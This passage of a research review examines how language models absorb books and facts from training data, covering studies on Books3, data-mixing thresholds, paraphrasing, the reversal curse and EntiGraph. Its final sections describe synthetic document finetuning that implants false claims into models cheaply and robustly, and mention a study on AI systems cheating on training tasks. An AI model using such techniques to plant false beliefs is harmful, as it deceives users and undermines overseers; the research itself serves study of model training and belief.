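This is compatible with Richmond's view that authors influence models mainly through what others write about them, since a model can learn a book's argument from a review without getting better at reciting the book.

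### What including a book adds

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tried to find out how adding an ordinary modern book to the training corpus affects a commercial model, which neither study of Gutenberg books shows. They used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer assembled for training language models. Meta is known to have used Books3 for Llama, but most developers do not disclose whether they used it.

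Jia and Nagaraj collected 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name and asked six models to supply it. For example, one passage from *The Lightning Thief* describes someone pulling his feet up onto a branch. The answer is "Grover", but the passage gives almost no clue. People score 0 per cent on similar tests, while the models averaged between 4 and 16 per cent.

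The test falls between recitation and recall. The model must have retained something about the book, but it doesn't have to reproduce a sentence. Because the passage is in the book's own words, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model could name Grover in reply to an ordinary question about the plot.

A plain comparison of books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because the collection might contain more of the books that people discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used a method from economics called instrumental variables. It relies on something that affects whether a book is in the collection but has no other effect on the score. They chose the year of publication, because Books3 has a great many books from about 2011 to 2018 and far fewer from later years. The calculation has two steps:

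predicted inclusion = a + b × (share of Books3 published in the same year)

score = c + d × predicted inclusion

Here *d* estimates how much inclusion raises a book's score. The increase was 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o, more than a fifth of each model's average score. It was between 1.0 and 1.3 points for Llama 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 7 to 9 per cent of the average. The smallest model, Llama 8B, showed no detectable effect, although it was probably trained on much the same text as Llama 70B.

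The method fails if the year of publication affects scores in some other way. A novel from 2013 may have more fan pages and excerpts online than one from 1975, while a novel from 2022 had little time to attract any before developers collected their data. Controlling for Goodreads reviews and ratings barely changed the results, but those only roughly measure what is online. The models may also have trained on other pirated collections with a similar spread of years. The extra text would then still explain the higher scores, but it would not have come from Books3.

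The effect was larger for less popular books. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, inclusion seemed to lower the score, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. They attribute the general pattern to the summaries, reviews and other substitutes for a popular book that the corpus already contains. The logarithmic rule for copies is consistent with this explanation, since one more copy makes much less difference for a book that already has 100 than for a book that has one.

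These results are consistent with the Hubble experiments, where a single copy of a passage left no clear trace, because a novel repeats its characters' names hundreds of times. One copy of the book gives a model many exposures to the fact that a boy called Grover is in the story, but only one exposure to a sentence that occurs once. It also gives many exposures to the book's main thesis if the author keeps returning to it.

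### How many facts a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also distinguish exposures from passes, because a single pass over a corpus can expose a model to the same fact 1,000 times. They measured how much knowledge a model can hold by training models on invented biographies. Nobody can guess an invented person's birthday, so researchers can calculate exactly how much information a model must have stored to know it. They measure this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A month chosen at random carries about 3.6 bits, because there are 12 months and 2 to the power of 3.6 is about 12.

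The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

One book takes up almost none of that capacity. Suppose *Unwitnessed Promises* makes 2,000 separate claims of 50 bits each. That is 100,000 bits, which would fit in 50,000 of the model's 7 billion weights. A simple lack of capacity therefore wouldn't explain why a model forgets the book.

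How much a model remembers of the book also depends on what else is in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in low-value text greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. They reversed much of this loss by marking the useful text with its source, such as the name of its website. A model can learn that facts following "wikipedia.org" tend to come up again, and store more of them.

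Marking sources may matter especially for books. A book of 130,000 tokens fills about 16 of the sequences that Soofi S trained on, and its title page appears in only the first. Unless the developers add a label, the other 15 may contain nothing that identifies the author or the work. Labeling the sequences would take less compute than training on extra copies, but the evidence for labeling comes from invented biographies and may not apply to a book of arguments.

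### When more exposures are not enough

Competition from other text can also stop a model from learning anything from a source. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. Each biography gave five facts about a person, in wording that varied between appearances. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

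With 320,000 biographies and a model of 70 million weights, accuracy stayed near zero until the biographies made up more than 30 per cent of training. A model of 410 million weights, training on 1.28 million biographies, also learned almost nothing at 30 per cent, but got 80 per cent of the facts right at 40 per cent. The obvious objection is that a longer run would give the model enough exposures at the lower share. The researchers tested this by training the smaller model for 16 times as long:

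| Biographies' share of training | Total training tokens | Exposures to each biography | Average gap between exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 billion | about 200 | 160 million tokens | Almost nothing learned |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | 160 million tokens | Almost nothing learned |
| 35% | 32 billion | about 350 | 91 million tokens | Accuracy above zero and rising with share |

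The second run gave the model nearly nine times as many exposures as the third but had much less effect. Compared with the first run, the second increased the number of exposures without changing their share, while the third added far fewer exposures but brought them closer together.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having a limited amount of storage, which training uses wherever it reduces the average loss most. Storing one more bit about the biographies is worthwhile when

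r × p > (1 − r) × m

where *r* is the biographies' share of training, *p* is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies, and *m* is how much one more bit of storage would reduce the loss on web text. If the left side is smaller, the model does better overall by spending that storage on web text, however long training lasts. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible use of the storage, which real training only approximates.

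A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so *m* is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. In the experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power of about 1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about one-fourteenth as frequent. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training, though the slope varied between families.

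The threshold applies to each fact, so the share of training a source needs before the model remembers it depends on how many facts it contains. A set of 10,000 biographies at 1 per cent of training gives each person the same exposure as a set of 320,000 at 32 per cent. A 30 per cent threshold for this dataset does not mean that a book would need to fill 30 per cent of a corpus.

The rule can also be roughly compared with the results for the Hubble passages. At the 30 per cent threshold, a biography appeared about once every 107 million tokens. Adjusting that rate for model size gives thresholds of about 180 copies in 500 billion tokens for the smaller Hubble model and 19 for the larger. The test based on loss went from weak to near-perfect between 64 and 256 copies for the smaller model and between 16 and 64 for the larger. Remembering a passage verbatim is different from remembering biographical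 facts, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

For a model with 70 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 50 exposures. This extends the rule to a model a thousand times the size of the one it starts from, so even the order of magnitude could be wrong. If the estimate is roughly right, four passes over *Unwitnessed Promises* would not teach the model a detail that the book mentions once. They could teach it the main thesis if the author restates that thesis on every tenth page, and 2,000 reviews that state the thesis would be more than enough on their own.

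Real books will not show such a clean threshold. Gu and colleagues point out that a varied source contains different kinds of knowledge, each with its own critical frequency, so a model may learn some of it and miss the rest. They found a similar jump when they mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope of a line, which suggests the effect is not limited to isolated facts. Nobody in these experiments tested whether the same is true of philosophical arguments.

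Since the threshold applies to each fact, a model can sometimes learn more facts when a developer removes some from its training data. Gu and colleagues found that a 410-million-weight model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, so they removed some at random to make the rest come up more often. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 24 per cent, and keeping 56 per cent raised it to 40 per cent, but at 62.5 per cent accuracy dropped back to nearly zero. When real biographies from Wikipedia made up 10 per cent of training, discarding half led the model to learn four times as many facts.

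Anyone who wants models to absorb the great works therefore has a reason to keep the list short. Ten passes over 300 works of 130,000 tokens each use 390 million tokens, and so do 100 passes over 30 of them. If ten passes leave most of the content below the threshold, a model could retain more from the shorter list, as long as that much repetition doesn't damage it in other ways.

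## Why varied restatements make a text usable when copies may not

Extra copies can teach a model to reproduce a passage without making it any better at using the content. In the Hubble experiments, models that trained on more copies of a test question got slightly worse at answering it in a new format. Gu and colleagues reworded their biographies between appearances, so their estimates of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact apply to varied text. Ten passes over a book repeat the same sentences in the same order, and may be much less effective than ten reworded versions.

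### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the difference in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, subtitled *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. In the basic version, the person's name appeared only in the first sentence and the facts always came in the same order.

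The researchers trained small models on these biographies alone. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The models had practised every type of question, but for the second half of the people they had to get the answers from the biographies.

A model trained on one biography per person could predict the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99 per cent of the time, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33 per cent, which were the only facts that always came directly after the name. Even after 1,350 exposures to each biography, a model with 682 million weights still failed on the test questions, whatever finetuning settings the researchers tried.

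Variation did solve it. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and the training settings the same and changed only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

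A single shuffle made results worse, probably because each person still had only one fixed text and the birth date no longer reliably followed the name. Rewording helped a lot, as did reordering, and combining them almost eliminated the failure.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read a fact, such as the employer, from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier did no better than guessing until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had learned which employer follows a particular combination of birth date, city, university and subject, so a question that gave only the person's name contained none of those cues.

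In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. The employer, "Meta", sometimes comes before the birth date and sometimes after it. Only the name always comes first, so training reduces the loss by linking the employer to the name. A further test gave the model only a name, and a classifier's accuracy at reading the facts then closely matched the model's accuracy at answering questions.

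Other text in the corpus can make up for some of the missing variety. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, left the original people with one, and finetuned only on questions about the added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Replacing the varied biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. A model might similarly be better able to answer questions about a book that nobody has reviewed if its corpus contains many other much-discussed books that are similar enough in form.

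Adding questions to the pretraining text also helped. A model trained on one biography of each person and questions about half of the people answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that finetuning often comes too late to make a memorised text usable. They advise developers to rewrite rare but important material before pretraining, and say that a small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need to have learned the facts beforehand.

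### Facts that work in only one direction

Rewording may still leave a gap if every version presents the content in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all keeping the name and the description in the original order.

When the description came first in training, the largest model supplied the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name just 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50 per cent in the original direction and zero in reverse. In that reverse test, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same dataset. Enlarging the dataset to 40,000 examples did not help.

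The same model could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights. This explains why a model can seem to understand a statement while reading it but be unable to use it later.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect in GPT-4, using 1,000 real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when asked for that parent's child, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, they found a similar gap in Llama models that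 had no post-training.

Later work found that the effect depends partly on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored zero on a reversed test, while GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80 per cent. A modified form of finetuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. But learning to fill gaps does not always help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model only to predict hidden words, and it still could not answer most questions about the invented biographies. It tended to predict a hidden word from the words closest to it, such as a city from the state beside it, and so never linked the fact to the person.

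Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order, keeping names and certain other phrases intact. The models did far better on questions that reversed the order in which a text stated a fact. The researchers note that even training on trillions of tokens does not remove the difficulty with such questions, since most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

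Order could also matter for arguments, though these experiments tested only short facts. Suppose every chapter of *Unwitnessed Promises* states the thesis and then illustrates it. When a trustee asks a model about the donor's paintings, the model has to go the other way, from an example to the thesis. Reviews that start with a dead relative's request or a broken engagement and then introduce the philosopher would give it practice at this.

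### Hundreds of times as much text about the same articles

Real prose contains far more than six facts, and a program can't shuffle its sentences without destroying the sense. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a language model to create the variety. They started with 265 articles and short books from an existing reading comprehension test, totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a model first lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. Then, with the document still in view, it writes about how two or three of these relate, and repeats this for many different pairs and triplets.

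GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times the length of the original articles. Yang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on two passes over that text, mixed with ordinary web text. They tested the model on 4,609 four-choice questions about the articles. Each question named the article and its author, but the model could not consult the article.

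The score rose from 39.5 per cent before this training to 56.2 per cent after it. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the articles, so the smaller model had probably learned their content from the new text, and not just material GPT-4 could already supply. The original Llama scored 60.4 per cent when it could search for the right passages, so training on the new text gave about 80 per cent of the improvement that search did. Training and search together gave 62.6 per cent.

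Training on the original articles lowered the model's score, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of web text in the mix. They suggest that heavy repetition of a small, narrow set of texts may damage a model's general command of English, and that the articles may present each piece of knowledge in too few ways. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same experiment and still presents both explanations as conjectures. If the damage to English explains most of the lower score, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a book in ordinary pretraining, where the rest of the corpus would prevent that damage.

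To compare EntiGraph with paraphrasing, Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite the articles repeatedly using three different instructions. They stopped at 38 million tokens because the scores from training on the paraphrases were already clearly behind EntiGraph's and rising more slowly. A paraphrase keeps the structure of the original, so two ideas ten pages apart stay ten pages apart, while EntiGraph puts them in the same paragraph.

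EntiGraph's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. To explain this, Yang and colleagues built a simplified model of learning in which training stores only the connections that a text states outright. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model learns those two connections but not the one between A and C until some other text spells it out. They derive a formula for the share of connections the model has learned:

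share learned ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share that the originals state, *C* is the further share that a reader could deduce from them, and *t* is the number of machine-written descriptions. The missing connections fall into groups, where *μₖ* is the size of a group as a fraction of the total and *aₖ* is the chance that one more description supplies a given connection in it. Easy connections soon run out and hard ones take much longer, so the curve rises quickly at first, then by similar amounts for each doubling of *t*, and finally levels off. The formula fits the measured scores well, but the experiment stopped before any levelling off. The formula also implies that no amount of commentary derived from a text can add a connection that does not follow from it.

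In one example, after EntiGraph training and some instruction finetuning, the researchers asked the model how dentistry in the United States had changed. The question did not mention David Plotz's article "Defining Decay Down", but the answer included its point about the growth of cosmetic dentistry. The model could have learned that elsewhere, and one chosen example does not show how often the model uses an article this way. In more systematic tests, the researchers asked for summaries from memory. When they asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the articles' main points and only a few more errors.

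### Paraphrases and other kinds of restatement

EntiGraph does not show what kind of variety matters or whether its advantage depends on the quantity of text. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) held the quantity fixed. They chose 36 documents too recent to be in the training data of the OLMo 2 models: twelve computer science papers, twelve American appeal court opinions and twelve medical case reports. They had a model write paraphrases of each document, along with "auxiliary views" that explain the same material as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a set of questions and answers.

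In one experiment, they resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight model from a saved copy, with its original data and settings, and added the documents to each of 100 updates. Every version of the model trained on the same number of tokens about the documents. One set of multiple-choice questions asked about facts stated in the originals, and another required the model to combine facts:

| Added text | Stated facts | Inferences |
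|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repeating the originals had little effect on the inference questions, and paraphrases did no better. Auxiliary views added several points on both tests, even for a model that never trained on the originals. The last two rows differ by only five or six answers out of 322 inference questions, so it isn't clear that leaving out the originals helped.

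The originals still mattered for wording. When Lee and colleagues measured the probability of an exact phrase from the source, the model trained only on auxiliary views did worse than the one trained on repeated originals, and the one trained on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views did best. A developer who wants a model to both quote and explain a book would therefore keep the original text in the training mix.

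Lee and colleagues checked whether the auxiliary views gave away the answers, and found fewer answer phrases in them than in the originals or the paraphrases. Eleven versions of the views, written by models of different sizes and families, all worked better than paraphrases for teaching the facts, and the views written by stronger models had no advantage. Views from models that wrote more text tended to give better results, which fits EntiGraph's rising curve.

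The size of the model being trained did matter. Auxiliary views barely helped a model with 1 billion weights, but they helped one with 7 billion, and the benefit kept increasing with size up to 32 billion, the largest tested. The pattern was similar for human-written explanations from the web, though the researchers tried these for only two documents.

Adding textbook chapters on a document's prerequisites improved learning, especially on inferences, while adding the works it cites helped more with facts. But when the researchers matched the number of tokens, neither kind of background reading consistently beat paraphrases of the document itself.

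### Why studies disagreed about paraphrasing

Before this work, researchers had reported opposite results for simple paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li found very large gains, but Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into a model's pretraining data in 2024, found that the model learned facts less well from paraphrases than from exact copies.

Lee and colleagues trace the conflict mainly to batch size, the number of sequences in each update. In a separate test with six documents, they trained the 7-billion-weight model in batches of 64 sequences. When they repeated only the originals, the model's inferences improved for about 20 exposures, levelled off, and then got sharply worse as it overfitted. When they rotated between each original and nine paraphrases, its inferences kept improving until about 40 exposures. The 1-billion-weight model did slightly worse with paraphrases than without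 them.

Repeating the originals stopped causing this collapse when batches were larger. Each update then averaged over a larger amount of general text, which seems to limit overfitting much as paraphrasing does. With 256 sequences per batch, repeated originals worked almost as well as paraphrases for inferences, and better for stated facts in two of the model sizes.

The two earlier studies were at opposite ends of this range. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million. Batch size plausibly explains much of the disagreement, but the studies differed in other ways too. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained only on biographies, so there was no general text to limit overfitting at any batch size.

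The figures of 20 and 40 exposures don't show how often a developer should repeat a book. The model was trained on each document in consecutive updates, while four passes over a book in ordinary pretraining might be months apart. Soofi S also used 25 million tokens per update, far more than either study. On this evidence, lightly rewording a book would add little in a run like that, but explanations in new forms could still help.

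### Complete notes that teach less than scattered documents

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found that compact lists of facts worked worst as training text, though they might seem ideal if a model needs many exposures to a fact. The researchers had GPT-4o invent about 100 realistic events and write a structured outline of the people, places and details in each. GPT-4o then used the outlines to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. In training, this material made up 5 per cent of each batch, and the rest was ordinary web text.

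Models trained on the outlines soon memorised them, with a loss close to zero, but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on the varied documents improved most. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference, so the facts didn't need to appear in every style.

The outlines made up a much smaller dataset, so training went through them many more times. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of too little variety from that of too much repetition.

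Training also improved answers about events that the researchers had left out, almost as much as it improved answers about the included events. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented names and plots tend to look like, which would help them guess the right option. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from facts and how much from style. The same objection applies to any experiment in which similar models write both the training text and the questions, but it applies less to EntiGraph, whose questions came from an existing test.

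### Rephrasing in production models

Some developers already rewrite training text for large models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that Moonshot rephrased the factual part of the corpus up to twice, so that training would cover each fact several times in different styles, with fewer passes over the same sentences.

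Moonshot, a developer of very large models, compared rephrasing with repetition on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, one pass over rephrased text beat ten passes over the original. This seems to conflict with the weak results for paraphrases in large batches, but a rewrite in a new style may be closer to a blog post or textbook chapter than to a light paraphrase. SimpleQA also tests isolated facts, not whether a model can apply an argument.

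Developers can combine rewriting with repetition. SKT, a South Korean telecommunications company, trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including books and machine-written text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating some of that text from existing documents and some from lists of topics, and also giving selected sources more weight. It does not report how much each method contributed.

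### What this suggests for a book

Commentary, summaries and disputes about a book may do more than further copies of it to help a model use its ideas. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared copies of a whole book with an equal amount of human writing about it. In the closest experiment, a model trained only on auxiliary views of a document answered questions about it better than a model trained on the document itself. If the inference is right, it supports Richmond's argument about influence through other people's writing.

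A single copy of a book also provides some variety. If *Unwitnessed Promises* defends its thesis against an objection in chapter three and applies it to wills in chapter seven, one copy presents the thesis in different words and next to different ideas.

Human commentary could still be less effective than auxiliary views. The models that wrote the views were given the document and asked only to explain it, while reviewers may repeat popular errors of the kind Goedecke complains about.

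A developer could generate the commentary instead. At EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1, a book of 130,000 tokens would need 45.5 million tokens of new text, or about 0.05 per cent of a 100-billion-token midtraining run. That share is trivial, but 300 such books would need 13.7 billion tokens, nearly a seventh of the run.

This inference and Richmond's argument could be tested in the same basic way, by comparing a version of a model trained on twenty copies of a book with one trained on a single copy and nineteen books' worth of human commentary. Researchers could add a third version trained on one copy and nineteen books' worth of paraphrase, and a fourth trained on commentary alone, with the total number of tokens equal in all four. A fifth version, trained on commentary about a different book, would show how much of any effect comes from learning the style of such writing. The book would have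 to be newer than the model's original training data.

The researchers would then ask each version to continue passages, answer questions about the argument and write the memo to the museum's trustees. They would have to remove any commentary that discusses museums and donors, or the memo would test only recall of a review. They would also need models of several sizes, because commentary might help a large model but not a small one. If the inference is right, the version with twenty copies will be best at continuing passages, and the versions with commentary will write memos that apply the thesis more often. If twenty copies also produced the better memos, a developer would have little reason to add anything except more copies.

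## When a model treats what it has read as true

A model that can apply a book's argument in a memo may still not treat the argument as true. Most of the experiments on restatement used new facts that nothing else in the training data contradicted, so the models had no competing answer to give. A real corpus contains many contradictions. It includes both astronomy textbooks and flat-earth forums, and training rewards the model for predicting both.

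To predict text well, a model has to learn who says what as well as what is true. The most probable continuation of "According to the Flat Earth Society" is a claim that an astronomer would reject, while the most probable continuation of an exam question about the shape of the planet is the accepted answer. When a review of *Unwitnessed Promises* says "The author argues that", a model can predict the rest of the sentence perfectly without giving the thesis as its own answer.

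### Gwern's argument about fiction

Gwern treats fiction as an extreme case of this. In his view, nonfiction helps a model predict many unrelated texts, while a novel mostly helps it predict similar text. His example is the Floo Network, the magical fireplaces through which wizards travel in the Harry Potter books. Models can describe it in detail, but they never recommend it to someone late for work. He concludes that models keep what they learn from a story separate from the rest of what they learn until some nonfiction repeats it.

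He also points out that developers often give extra weight to Wikipedia and scientific papers, but he can't recall a training mix that did so for fiction. This is weak evidence about whether models believe a source, because developers such as Olmo 3's choose weights by scores on test tasks, and a source can fail to raise those scores whether or not the model believes it.

The Floo Network is a weak example too. Almost no text about commuting mentions magical fireplaces, so a model can leave them out without judging whether they exist. They also conflict with everything else in the corpus about transport. A harder case would be a claim a reader might believe, such as a thriller's passing remark that a certain seaweed soothes jellyfish stings.

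Some of what a model learns from fiction carries over to nonfiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older model that predicts hidden words. The versions differed only in which 2 billion words they were trained on. Training on fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles. But a model could learn how people talk from a novel without treating the plot as true.

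### Implanting false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested belief by trying to make models believe things that are false. They chose 24 claims in four groups, according to how strongly each claim conflicts with what a model already knows:

| Group | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the training data ends before the event |
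| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, further training on many machine-written documents that all state or assume the same content. For each claim, they began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The details made up for a claim about share prices include a researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profited from the discovery. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, listed specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them.

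This produced 40,000 documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens, and cost as little as $16 with a cheap model. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned the assistant version of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, usually on one claim at a time. For comparison, they also tried to instil the claims through persuasive instructions in the prompt and by directly editing single associations in the weights.

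### Whether the models used and defended the claims

One set of tests checked whether a model applied a claim that the question didn't mention. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the scores exclude answers it found ambiguous.

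The finetuned models used most of the claims in this way, though results were weakest for egregious ones. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The models also gave the false answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Instructions in the prompt also worked well on these tests, but directly editing the weights did not.

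The finetuned models held their claims more firmly than the prompted ones when the researchers challenged them. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Models that had a claim only from the prompt often abandoned it, while the finetuned models mostly kept theirs and, in debate, tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented account.

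Models' apparent belief in egregiously false claims was much more fragile and depended on the question asked. A model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage that stated it.

Reasoning for longer didn't help the model reject implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and pushed it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through its reasoning no more than about 10 per cent of the time. In one case it noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning gives models no incentive to question what they already believe.

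### What the model's internal state adds

A model could do all this without believing the claims, so the researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The first kind learned to tell true statements from false ones in general knowledge. It mostly classified the false versions of the implanted claims as true and the true versions as false. However, claims that came only from the prompt also passed this test, and models gave those claims up under pressure. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

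In a stricter test, researchers put 20 false claims and 20 true ones into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and included 20 topics they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe picked out the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

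Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have been treating the claim as false. The machine-written documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

The best predictor of success was how plausible each claim was before finetuning. The researchers measured this by giving the model a choice between the true and false versions and recording how much probability it put on the false one. That probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that nobody should assume an attempt to implant a belief has worked, and reports similar trouble with implausible claims in its own experiments.

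More text doesn't guarantee that a belief will have the effects its designers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, set in a world where people had come to see AI systems' cheating on their training tasks as helpful for safety. The documents were meant to stop models that learn to cheat from becoming worse behaved in general, but they failed, even though they contained ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for a claim.

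### How much text a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues repeated the finetuning with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). By 10,000 documents, the models readily gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims, while belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more documents.

The 2,000 imagined reviews of *Unwitnessed Promises* total 2.6 million tokens, which is inside that range, but the comparison overstates their likely influence. The false documents made up half of a short run at the end of training, and the run included no arguments against them. The reviews would make up about one part in 6 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and some of the reviewers would reject the thesis.

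The researchers also tested variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts produced them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the original account. Variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage for auxiliary views over paraphrases when they tested inferences.

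Repetition could replace some of the documents. The researchers kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents and made more passes over each. This did not reduce the model's belief in the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, however, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. A developer with a short text and a plausible thesis might therefore have some success by repeating the text, at least if the aim is for the model to endorse the thesis when asked.

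The documents' content affected belief much more than their realism did. The researchers started with poor drafts, some with blanks such as "[Name Here]" still in them, and had a model revise one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed better with the underlying account and stated it more directly. If agreement between documents matters this much for a single fact, that is a problem for the plan to train models on several hundred great works, because their authors disagree about nearly everything.

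Without precautions, heavily finetuned models brought up their implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model that had learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this. So did starting every document with the same marker and leaving the marker out of the loss, which taught the model to produce such text mainly when the marker was present. Neither measure weakened the models' belief in the implanted claims much.

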